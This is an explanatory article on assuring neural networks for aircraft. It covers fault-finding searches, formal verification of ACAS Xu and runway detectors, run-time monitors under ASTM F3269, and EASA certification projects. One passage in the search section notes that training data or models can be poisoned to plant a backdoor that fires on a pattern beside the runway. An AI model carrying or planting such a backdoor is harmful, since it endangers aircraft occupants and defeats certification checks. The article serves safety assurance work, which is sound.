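The same talk presents a flight demonstration of a neural network for collision avoidance. Cofer says that run-time assurance, in which conventional software monitors the system in operation and intervenes when necessary, guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviours. The guarantee therefore applies to the aircraft's behaviour and does not depend on finding any odd responses the network may have had. Under the Overarching Properties, this is an argument for innocuity.

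Collins Aerospace had already reached that position in 2020. Its *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* states that the company could not assure the learned component itself as comprehensively as safety requires. Work on detection has continued, and Späth and Daw presented a paper on it at an avionics conference in 2024. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which cites them, proposes safety by design as a way to certify networks. The move towards containment makes sense given how weak the detection methods are, but it shifts the burden of proof to the containment software.

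### What can a clean search prove?

When random tests drawn from real operating conditions find no failure, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions. A directed search, such as an adversarial search or an adaptive stress test, gives no such limit because it picks inputs that seem likely to cause a failure. If the search finds no failure, it may have missed one, as in the ACAS X experiments.

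A team can find out something about the search by planting faults. It could train 20 versions of the detector with known accidental cues, run the search on each, and count how many it exposes. Suppose the engineers start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the real detector relies on a cue of this kind, and the search then finds nothing:

```
search finds 18 of 20 planted cues:   0.3*0.1 / (0.3*0.1 + 0.7) = 4%
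search finds  4 of 20 planted cues:   0.3*0.8 / (0.3*0.8 + 0.7) = 26%
```

With the good search, the chance of a hidden cue falls from 30% to 4%, but with the poor search it barely falls. The engineers need the planted cues to tell which kind of search they have.

The 4% applies only to cues like the planted ones, and engineers can plant only the cues they think of. Until Brat's questions about machine learning faults are answered, nobody can say how well a planted set represents real faults. Some faults are also nearly impossible to find by searching. EASA's list of attacks includes poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data or the model, for instance to insert a backdoor. A detector with a backdoor could work correctly until a particular pattern appears beside the runway.

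Wojton and Porter, in a briefing for an Air Force advisory board, explain why more testing doesn't remove this difficulty. Testers always have to infer how a system will perform in situations they haven't tried, and to do so they need a model of how it makes decisions. An engineer who has read the code of the landing-gear warning can infer from a test at 600 feet what happens at 700 feet. Wojton and Porter say such inferences are not possible for a black box.

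An applicant can therefore claim only that a named method, with a measured success rate on named kinds of fault, found nothing in the conditions it covered. That can be good evidence against a particular suspicion, such as reliance on the runway's position, but it can't establish that unintended behaviour is absent. EASA allows for this in its concept of residual risk, the risk that remains when an applicant can meet some objectives only in part. The applicant should first reduce that risk as far as the design allows and then mitigate what is left.

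## What can mathematical proof establish about a neural network?

Formal verification can prove that a neural network has a given property for every input in a specified region, whereas testers must infer how it behaves on inputs they haven't tried. An engineer specifies the region and the property, and a program searches for a violation. The program may prove that there is none, find one (a counterexample), or stop without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

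Attempting a proof can reveal errors that coverage testing misses. In the toy height network, two tests met the Level A coverage criterion without revealing the false alarm at 4,000 feet. Suppose an engineer instead tries to prove that the network never warns between 500 and 45,000 feet. Up to 2,000 feet the score is 5 − h, which is never positive in this region. Above 2,000 feet the score is 5 − h + 2(h − 20), or h − 35, so the program returns a counterexample somewhere above 3,500 feet. But if the engineer had ended the region at 2,000 feet, the program would have proved the property without revealing the false alarm.

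### A bound that is too loose

Engineers call units like the toy network's, which turn a negative sum into zero, rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Take a network with two of them, whose inputs x and y each lie between 0 and 1:

```
output = ReLU(x - y) + ReLU(y - x)
```

The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5. Interval analysis replaces each number with the range of values it can take, and carries the ranges through the formula:

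```
x - y  is between -1 and 1,  so ReLU(x - y) is between 0 and 1
y - x  is between -1 and 1,  so ReLU(y - x) is between 0 and 1
output is between 0 and 2
```

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. No input reaches 2, because the first term is 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, and the second is 1 only when x is 0 and y is 1. Interval analysis gives 2 because it treats the two terms as independent.

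Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least as large as y, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If y is larger, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. The two cases cover every input and the output is at most 1 in both, so the property holds.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) defines a verification method as sound if it confirms a property only when the property is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Interval analysis alone is sound, but it is incomplete because it failed to confirm a true property here. Splitting the problem into cases can make a method complete. Once a program has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can find its exact maximum in each case.

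Completeness takes a lot of computation because each split can double the number of cases. One split was enough in the example above because knowing which input is larger determines whether each ReLU is active. In the worst case, n ReLUs need 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any method is fast on every network.

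A program can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of x and y gives four boxes, and interval analysis finds a bound of 1 in each. This works well for a network with five inputs, but a small image of 112 × 112 pixels has 12,544 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2¹²⁵⁴⁴ boxes.

### Replacing a table with 45 networks

Most research on proofs for aircraft networks has used ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes (4 according to slides by Pagetti, 2023). That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table.

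There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes of memory.

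Testers had run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, whose inputs can take any value between the ones tested. They therefore developed Reluplex, which is based on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It works as follows:

1. Turn the property around and look for an input in the region that violates it. Everything in this search is linear except the ReLUs.
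2. Give each ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and let them disagree at first.
3. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy the linear part.
4. Repair the ReLUs whose two variables disagree. If one ReLU has needed five repairs, split on it.
5. If every condition holds, the values are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

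Reluplex is fast because it splits on few ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of them often settled the rest. They also compared it with other solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit on each. Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two. Gurobi ran out of time on every problem that required it to split, though it was quick on the others.

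They then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

| What the property requires | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
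| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | all proved | 6, 28 and 50 hours |

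The proofs for an aircraft directly ahead are the most impressive, because they rule out a dangerous answer for infinitely many inputs, which no number of simulated encounters could do. The 35 networks that violated the second property turned out to be acceptable. The mistake was in the property, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The other refutation revealed a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it. Retraining changes the weights, so the network's owner would have to repeat every proof.

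Katz and colleagues also measured how far they could move the inputs from five arbitrary points before the network's advice changed. At three points, the advice stayed the same even under the largest change they tried. At the other two, it changed at a quarter to a half of that size. A team therefore can't assume that a margin proved at one point applies at another.

Proving these properties does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That proof would have to include the aircraft's motion and the whole sequence of advisories (the closed loop), which Katz and colleagues left to later work. A 2022 paper cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) examined the closed loop, and its title calls the networks' early prototype "unsafe".

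### Keeping the table where the proof fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues pair the networks with a conventional component, called a safety net, that must guarantee safety over the whole operational domain. The networks therefore don't have to be right everywhere. Pagetti describes the safety net as a backup for the places where the networks do not replicate the table well.

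In a design like this, a program divides the input ranges into boxes before the aircraft flies and tries to prove, for each box, that the network's advice agrees with the table's. The table records no answer between its entries, so the property to be proved can allow any advisory that the table gives at a neighbouring entry. Where the proof succeeds, the aircraft can discard that part of the table. Where the program finds a disagreement or stops without a result, the aircraft keeps the table entries and uses them instead of the network.

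An inconclusive proof therefore increases the memory needed but does not reduce safety. If the proof is inconclusive for boxes that hold 5% of a 2-gigabyte table, the aircraft has to carry 100 megabytes of the table, over 30 times the size of the networks. Better verification tools would reduce how much of the table it has to carry.

This seems the most convincing use of proof in the aviation work so far, because the table supplies the right answer for every input. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. Any mistake in the table carries over into the proof, but engineers can check the table with methods they already use. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), arranges the argument for ACAS Xu into patterns meant to fit the coming SAE and EUROCAE standard.

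### Formal methods as evidence for EASA

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), to study whether proofs could count towards approval, and published their report in April 2023. The project covered EASA's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. According to Cofer (2023), Collins wanted to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of objectives and demonstrate them on one of its own products.

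The example was a network that estimates how much longer a component, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. Collins also supplied networks for this task to the annual competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, so the properties are public. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list three kinds:

- **Robustness:** when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must not change too much.
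- **Monotonicity:** when an input shifts in one direction, the estimate must move the right way. For example, more vibration should never mean a longer remaining life.
- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

The last two look like ordinary engineering requirements, and a mechanic could say whether they are right. This makes the example a good demonstration of formal methods, but it is an easier case than a network that processes camera images, because its networks have at most 800 inputs, each a measurement with a known meaning.

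EASA later wrote that ForMuLA had identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". But EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) also says that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs, and EASA passed that work on to MLEAP.

### What the tools can handle

The VNN-COMP verification competition shows how much the tools have improved since Reluplex. It still includes the 186 ACAS Xu questions. In 2017 each question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 each tool had 116 seconds per question. The organisers chose that limit to keep the whole set within six hours, so it doesn't prove that every tool can answer every question in that time, but it would have been impractical in 2017.

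Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on one approach. They combine splitting with linear bound propagation, which they run on graphics processors. Instead of giving each unit a fixed range, this method bounds it by a straight line in the inputs. In the two-ReLU example, the inputs to both ReLUs lie between −1 and 1, and over that range a ReLU never rises above the line (z + 1)/2:

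```
output <= (x - y + 1)/2 + (y - x + 1)/2 = 1
```

Here x and y cancel out, which interval analysis could not achieve, and the property follows without a single split.

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, and the runner-up settled 2,437. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. That comparison slightly overstates what the tools can do, because difficulty depends on more than the number of weights, and some questions about the largest network involve changing only one pixel of an image. For object detection, the organisers used a version of the detector YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network, and images of only 52 × 52 pixels.

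Work on the original method continues as well. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the kind that most image detectors use.

### How much may a runway image change?

A Boeing network for landing finds 16 points on a runway, such as its corners and painted markings, and another program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude. The network has 75 layers and about two million weights, and it works on grey images shrunk from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that the 16 points stay in exactly the same pixels when the image changes slightly.

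They picked 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each proof. The table converts their results into grey levels, the 256 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. It assumes that the network's pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the reported contrast figures are deviations from the original contrast.

| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
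| Noise, each pixel changing separately | 0.0000026 grey levels | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.26 grey levels | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness, all pixels changing together | 0.013 grey levels | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.13 grey levels | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 13 grey levels | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 5% | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The brightness and contrast results could be useful. A shift of 13 grey levels is visible, and the proof covers every smaller shift as well. The proved noise level is so small that it has almost no practical meaning. If shrinking the image averages the original pixels, a change of one grey level in just one of them would exceed the proved limit about 400 times over. (The real limit may be much higher, because Kouvaros and colleagues tested nothing between the two noise levels in the table.)

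Noise is much harder than brightness because 12,544 pixels can all change independently and the proof has to cover the worst combination, whereas brightness is a single number. Restricting the noise to small patches helps. With patches 2 pixels wide around the key points, the network withstood noise of 2.5 grey levels in every image, but with patches 64 pixels wide it did so in none.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French research laboratory ONERA checked an earlier step, drawing a box around the runway (*Verification for Object Detection*, 2024). They used a small network and 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. A predicted box passed if its overlap with the correct box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered, so a box of the right size could be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still pass.

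| Change | Share of boxes proved stable |
|---|---|
| Noise of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 grey levels | 97%, 75%, 28% |
| Brightness shift of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 grey levels | 94%, 86%, 67% |
| Contrast change of 1%, 2% and 3% | 83%, 59%, 38% |

These shares depend heavily on the method of proof. When Cohen and colleagues used plain interval analysis on the network, they could not prove any box stable. When they used linear bounds for the network but plain intervals for the overlap score, the share at 0.15 grey levels of noise was 3% instead of 75%. The network was the same in each case, so a low share may reflect loose bounds rather than a poor detector.

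They also combined their results with Boeing's to estimate what a complete landing system could withstand, taking the lower limit at each step. For noise, the lower limit is Boeing's 0.0000026 grey levels. For conditions in which only some images pass, this method is too optimistic. If each step is stable on 80% of images, both may be stable on as few as 60%, because the failures may fall on different images. The two networks were also built separately and checked on different images, so the combination is only an illustration.

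Neither study used a detector of the size and resolution that a manufacturer would probably want. For such detectors, researchers tend to use statistics instead of proof. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to standard YOLO detectors to measure uncertainty about the runway's location. The method works on larger networks, but it gives a success rate on data similar to the test images, whereas a proof covers every image in its region. Bougacha and colleagues criticise landing studies of this kind, including Boeing's, for typically relying on proprietary data or a single simulator, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

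### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the property that someone stated. The detector whose box swings from side to side would pass every proof about accuracy. Once engineers know about the swinging, they can try to prove a limit on how far the box moves between frames. They can also go through the hazard analysis and state, for each hazard, what the network must never do. Both approaches are reasonable, and stating properties is useful in itself, but neither helps with behaviour that nobody has thought of. Covering that behaviour requires a complete reference, such as the ACAS Xu table.

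Camera images pose a more basic difficulty, because nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" with a formula. Boeing and Airbus therefore started from individual images and proved that small changes to them make little difference to the network's output. Their proofs cover only small changes to 20 and 40 images, and don't extend to a new airport or a wet runway. Boeing's property can hold even when the network's answer is wrong, because it compares the output with the network's own output on the original image.

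One approach is to describe the runway instead of the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) adds a mathematical model of the camera in front of the network, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position as input rather than pixels. The region is then a set of positions, which engineers can define, and the proof can cover the landing itself. This suits a runway because its outline follows from exact geometry. But the proof holds only for images that the camera model can produce, so if the model leaves out glare, the proof doesn't cover images with glare.

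Another approach is to have a second network generate the images. VNN-COMP includes a taxiing example in which a trained image generator feeds its images to a steering network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The ranges of four inputs are easy to split into smaller ones, but the two numbers for the surroundings can't represent much of what a camera records on a real taxiway. The team would also need separate evidence that the generator's images are realistic, which brings back the problem of validating a simulator.

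Proofs about camera movements avoid the generator, but so far they cover very small ones. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for indoor robots, includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots travels that far in about 0.14 microseconds. Researchers are working on this limitation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) and *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) both deal with changes of viewpoint or position.

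Choosing a less strict property can also make a proof possible. Requiring all 16 points to stay in the same pixels is stricter than a landing needs, since several small errors may hardly affect the calculated position. Luo and Liu instead set a joint limit on the errors of all the points, and could prove robustness in cases where checking each point separately failed. Their method is sound but incomplete. It returns "unknown" when it finds a possible violation, because the violation may result only from the method's loose bounds.

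### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. As a result, a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the network running on the aircraft.

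The verification program used by Katz and colleagues also rounds its arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness.

At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. The second time, they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Under that rule, 19 of the 747 proofs by the tool NNV counted as errors. The winning tool had no errors under either rule.

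The simplest remedy for rounding error is to prove a tighter bound than the property requires. In the two-ReLU example, the bound is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so tiny rounding errors can't matter. This doesn't work where two ACAS Xu advisories have nearly equal scores, so there the property has to accept either one. Some tools also account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does according to its developers. A longer-term aim of the competition is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that a certification authority wouldn't have to trust a large and complicated verifier.

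Converting a network for the aircraft's processor can change it more than these rounding errors do. A proof about the original network may not hold for the converted one, so the team should repeat the proof on the converted network, in the number format the aircraft will use.

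## Can monitoring in flight make up for missing evidence?

Tests and proofs leave much of a network's behaviour unexamined, so many designs add an in-flight safeguard. In run-time assurance, a conventionally developed monitor checks the ML constituent and switches to a simpler function when a monitored value crosses a limit. For example, a landing system could steer by camera until the monitor finds the camera's position estimate implausible, then abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around).

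The idea is older than deep learning. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 design for control systems. They also helped write the second edition of the F3269 standard, which describes the pattern for aircraft.

### How ASTM F3269 divides the work

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) describes a design in which four assured parts surround the "complex function", the part without conventional assurance. ASTM wrote the practice with drones in mind, but accepts that it may suit some systems on crewed aircraft. The last column of the table gives an invented example.

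| Part | Task | In a camera landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | does the main job | estimates position from images and steers |
| Input manager | checks the data that the assured parts use | rejects a frozen satellite position |
| Safety monitor | looks for misbehaviour | compares the camera and satellite positions |
| Switch | passes on one set of commands | selects camera guidance or the go-around |
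| Recovery function | keeps the aircraft safe | flies the go-around |

Designers set a bound that the aircraft must not cross, and a tighter threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline and can drift sideways at 0.2 metres per second. The monitor takes half a second to react, braking takes three seconds, and the monitor's own position may be wrong by 0.3 metres:

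```
threshold = 1.5 - 0.2 * (0.5 + 3) - 0.3 = 0.5 metres
```

The monitor has to intervene at half a metre, so the network can use only a third of the permitted width. A slower or less accurate monitor would leave the network even less width.

The pattern moves the assurance work from the network to the parts around it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function needs Level A, all four surrounding parts need Level A. The network can then have a lower level, so a camera capped at Level C could serve in a Level A landing function.

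In-flight monitoring can make up for missing evidence only if the monitor is outside the ML constituent. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor inside the boundary gets the same assurance level as the network. Either the monitor is then no more trustworthy than the network, or the team has to raise the network to the level the monitor needs. The team also has to show that no failure of the network can disable the monitor, for instance by overloading a processor they share.

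### What a monitor can check

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions from those that check the input and those that check the model's behaviour.

A monitor of the first kind checks whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, though it can check only what the aircraft measures. For a runway camera, a program can compare the aircraft's position and attitude, taken from satellite and inertial sensors, with LARD's six ranges. Where the ranges depend on one another, it could use the score that Christensen and colleagues calculate from recorded conditions. A rule like this has a written requirement, so engineers can develop it conventionally. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), from DLR, reports flight tests in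 which such monitoring appeared to help performance and safety.

The second kind looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used in development. Dario and colleagues adapted a simple method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*:

1. Measure four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
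2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%.
4. In flight, reject any image with a property outside its limits.

The third kind checks whether the output is physically plausible. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* borrows its check from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to find a faulty signal. Here the surplus comes from the runway's known shape:

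1. The network predicts where points such as the runway's corners appear in the image, and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the points best.
3. It calculates where the points should appear from there.
4. It divides the remaining mismatches by the predicted uncertainty, squares them and adds them up.
5. If the total is improbably large, it rejects the output.

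Four corners have eight coordinates, and the position and attitude use up six, which leaves two independent mismatches. If these are 2 pixels and 1 pixel, and the uncertainty is half a pixel, the total is 4² + 2² = 20. Ordinary errors would exceed that about once in 22,000 images. (The paper's pseudocode rejects an output when the probability density is high, which would throw out the good fits. This is presumably a slip.)

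The check can't detect an error that looks like a different aircraft position. If the network marks the corners of an identical parallel runway, they fit perfectly, but the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. A comparison with satellite navigation would catch this.

The same paper warns that a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so its own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the error. *GURU* (2026), on automating safety-critical engineering, also notes that such estimates get worse when the data change, which is when a check is most needed.

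### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a camera system fails on one approach in 1,000. Its monitor misses 5% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good approaches. In 100,000 approaches:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fails (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Camera works (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

The monitor reduces undetected failures to one in 20,000 but causes a needless go-around in about one approach in 100. About 91% of its alarms are false, which could lead pilots to doubt them. Go-arounds also carry some risk, so with these figures the monitor improves safety only if an undetected failure is more than about ten times as dangerous as a go-around. That is a safe assumption if the aircraft would otherwise land beside the runway, but less safe if the position error is small.

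The result is much worse if the monitor and the camera fail on the same inputs. Suppose the monitor still catches 95% of ordinary failures but none of those caused by glare:

| Share of camera failures caused by glare | Failures missed | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 20,000 approaches |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 1,900 |

In the last row, the monitor cuts the original failure rate by less than half. A miss rate that the team measured on artificial noise is weak evidence of the miss rate in glare.

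A monitor may not save much testing either. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of camera failures, the team needs to see it catch 59 failures out of 59. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 59,000 approaches, almost as many as the 60,000 or so needed to test the camera and monitor together against the one-in-20,000 limit. The team saves much testing only if it can produce realistic failures on purpose, or show from the monitor's design that the monitor can't miss them.

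### Results on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a small runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, after discarding over a third of the original training images for falling outside the approach cone. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

Their third monitor checked the detector's internal values rather than its output against the runway's shape. It recorded the ranges of those values for correct detections during training and rejected any detection that fell outside them. The last column below follows from their results.

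| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Good images rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors discarded 41% of the images, and the detector was wrong almost as often on the rest. The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. However, the ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within its permitted conditions, and the detector may still be right outside them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

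They then degraded the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. The image-property monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur, including the 58% that the detector still got right. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, about the same share as with the original images, and caught 16% of the errors.

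The internal-value monitor did worst under strong noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. This is a measured case of the shared failure in the glare example, because the monitor depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. All these rates are for single synthetic images, and a real system could also use the sequence of images during an approach.

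### Taxiing with a supervised network

In 2020, Collins Aerospace built a taxiing demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network that works like TaxiNet. The network described has about 100 layers and more than two million weights, and takes 360 × 200 pixel images from a camera on the wing.

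In the Collins Aerospace design, three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centreline independently:

- The preferred monitor adds up the velocities from GPS.
- If GPS is missing or less accurate, another finds the painted line by looking for edges in the camera image.
- If both are unavailable, the last one works from inertial measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would put it 1.5 metres out after 17 seconds, so it is only a stopgap.

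A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to go at normal speed, slow down or halt. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs meet the specifications. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, and the aircraft can resume normal speed if they do.

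Collins deliberately trained the network badly to produce failures. One version was trained only on morning images and taxied at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and taxied at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation shows individual runs and gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so it shows that the design can work but not how often. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a Boeing team in the same programme also implemented monitoring in a flight simulator.

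### When there is nothing safe to hand over to

Unlike a taxiing aircraft, an aircraft in the air can't stop when a monitor raises an alarm. A go-around only postpones the landing, and fog that set off the alarm may do so again on the next approach. An aircraft short of fuel has to land with whatever guidance it has.

F3269 deals with this by restricting operation. At every point where the network may operate, the design needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers have to develop it or forbid operation there. This approach is sound, but it may exclude the conditions for which the manufacturer wanted the network.

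Some functions do have a suitable fallback. The hybrid ACAS Xu design keeps parts of the original table for the cases its networks get wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a DLR cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, before it can reach people on the ground. This fallback would be unsuitable with passengers on board. They also describe a learned autopilot with two fallbacks, first an automatic recovery function and then the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot. A pilot can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but must notice the problem in time, and an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board.

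The monitor may be as hard to assure as the model. Collins asks in a presentation whether anyone can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Christensen and colleagues left neural out-of-distribution detectors out of their work because a learned detector needs its own training, assurance and ODD.

One reply is to use simple monitors. The image-property monitor learns only a lower and an upper limit for each of four properties from data. Engineers can read those eight numbers and develop the monitor's software to DO-178C Level A. That would give confidence that the software applies the limits correctly, but not that images within the limits are safe for the detector, and the frosted-blur results suggest that many aren't. A monitor that compares the aircraft's position with the edge of the taxiway is more convincing, because crossing that edge is the hazard itself.

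### Recording and review in service

Monitoring can keep producing evidence after approval if the aircraft records the images, outputs and alarms. Reviewers can sort the alarms into true and false and may find conditions missing from the ODD, such as glare on wet concrete. A fleet making 1,000 approaches a day would complete the 60,000 approaches from the earlier example in two months, but only after the aircraft enters service.

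Missed failures are harder to find than false alarms, because nothing marks them in the recording. In the earlier example, 5 of 98,906 quiet approaches contain a missed failure, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 5% chance of finding any. Automatically comparing every camera estimate with the path recorded by satellite navigation would be better. EASA also plans for explanations of a model's behaviour after operations, which can help investigators work out why a failure happened.

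Developers will want to use these recordings to improve the network. ASTM intends its pattern to allow such upgrades with little recertification. This is reasonable if the monitor stops the aircraft at a fixed distance from the centreline whatever the network does. If the safety case instead relies on multiplying the network's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate, the team would have to measure both rates again after an upgrade, because the new network may fail less often but on inputs that the monitor can't recognise.

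## How far have real certification projects got?

As of autumn 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA seems to have announced approving a learned system that affects aircraft safety. One traffic detector has been under review since December 2021, and the FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small advisory network. In most of the other projects with published evidence, engineers work through the assurance steps on a realistic example without seeking approval.

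### Rehearsing on a landing system

The best-known trial run for certification is EASA and Daedalean's CoDANN. Its first project used visual landing guidance as its example: a neural network finds the runway in camera images, and the system uses the result to guide the approach.

The main product was the W-shaped process, and EASA described the report on it as a major step in defining learning assurance. The first project left some topics out. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the partners spent another ten months on those topics and on the parts of EASA's AI programme outside learning assurance. They then announced that they had investigated every step of the W, but three years later EASA still did not have a proven method for every step.

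Nobody was applying for approval, so no authority had to accept an assurance level for the network. The partners studied the level, among other things. The safety chapter of EASA's *CoDANN II* covers it with out-of-distribution inputs and the conventional tracking software that filters the network's output. The level a landing network needs depends on the system around it, so these topics belong together.

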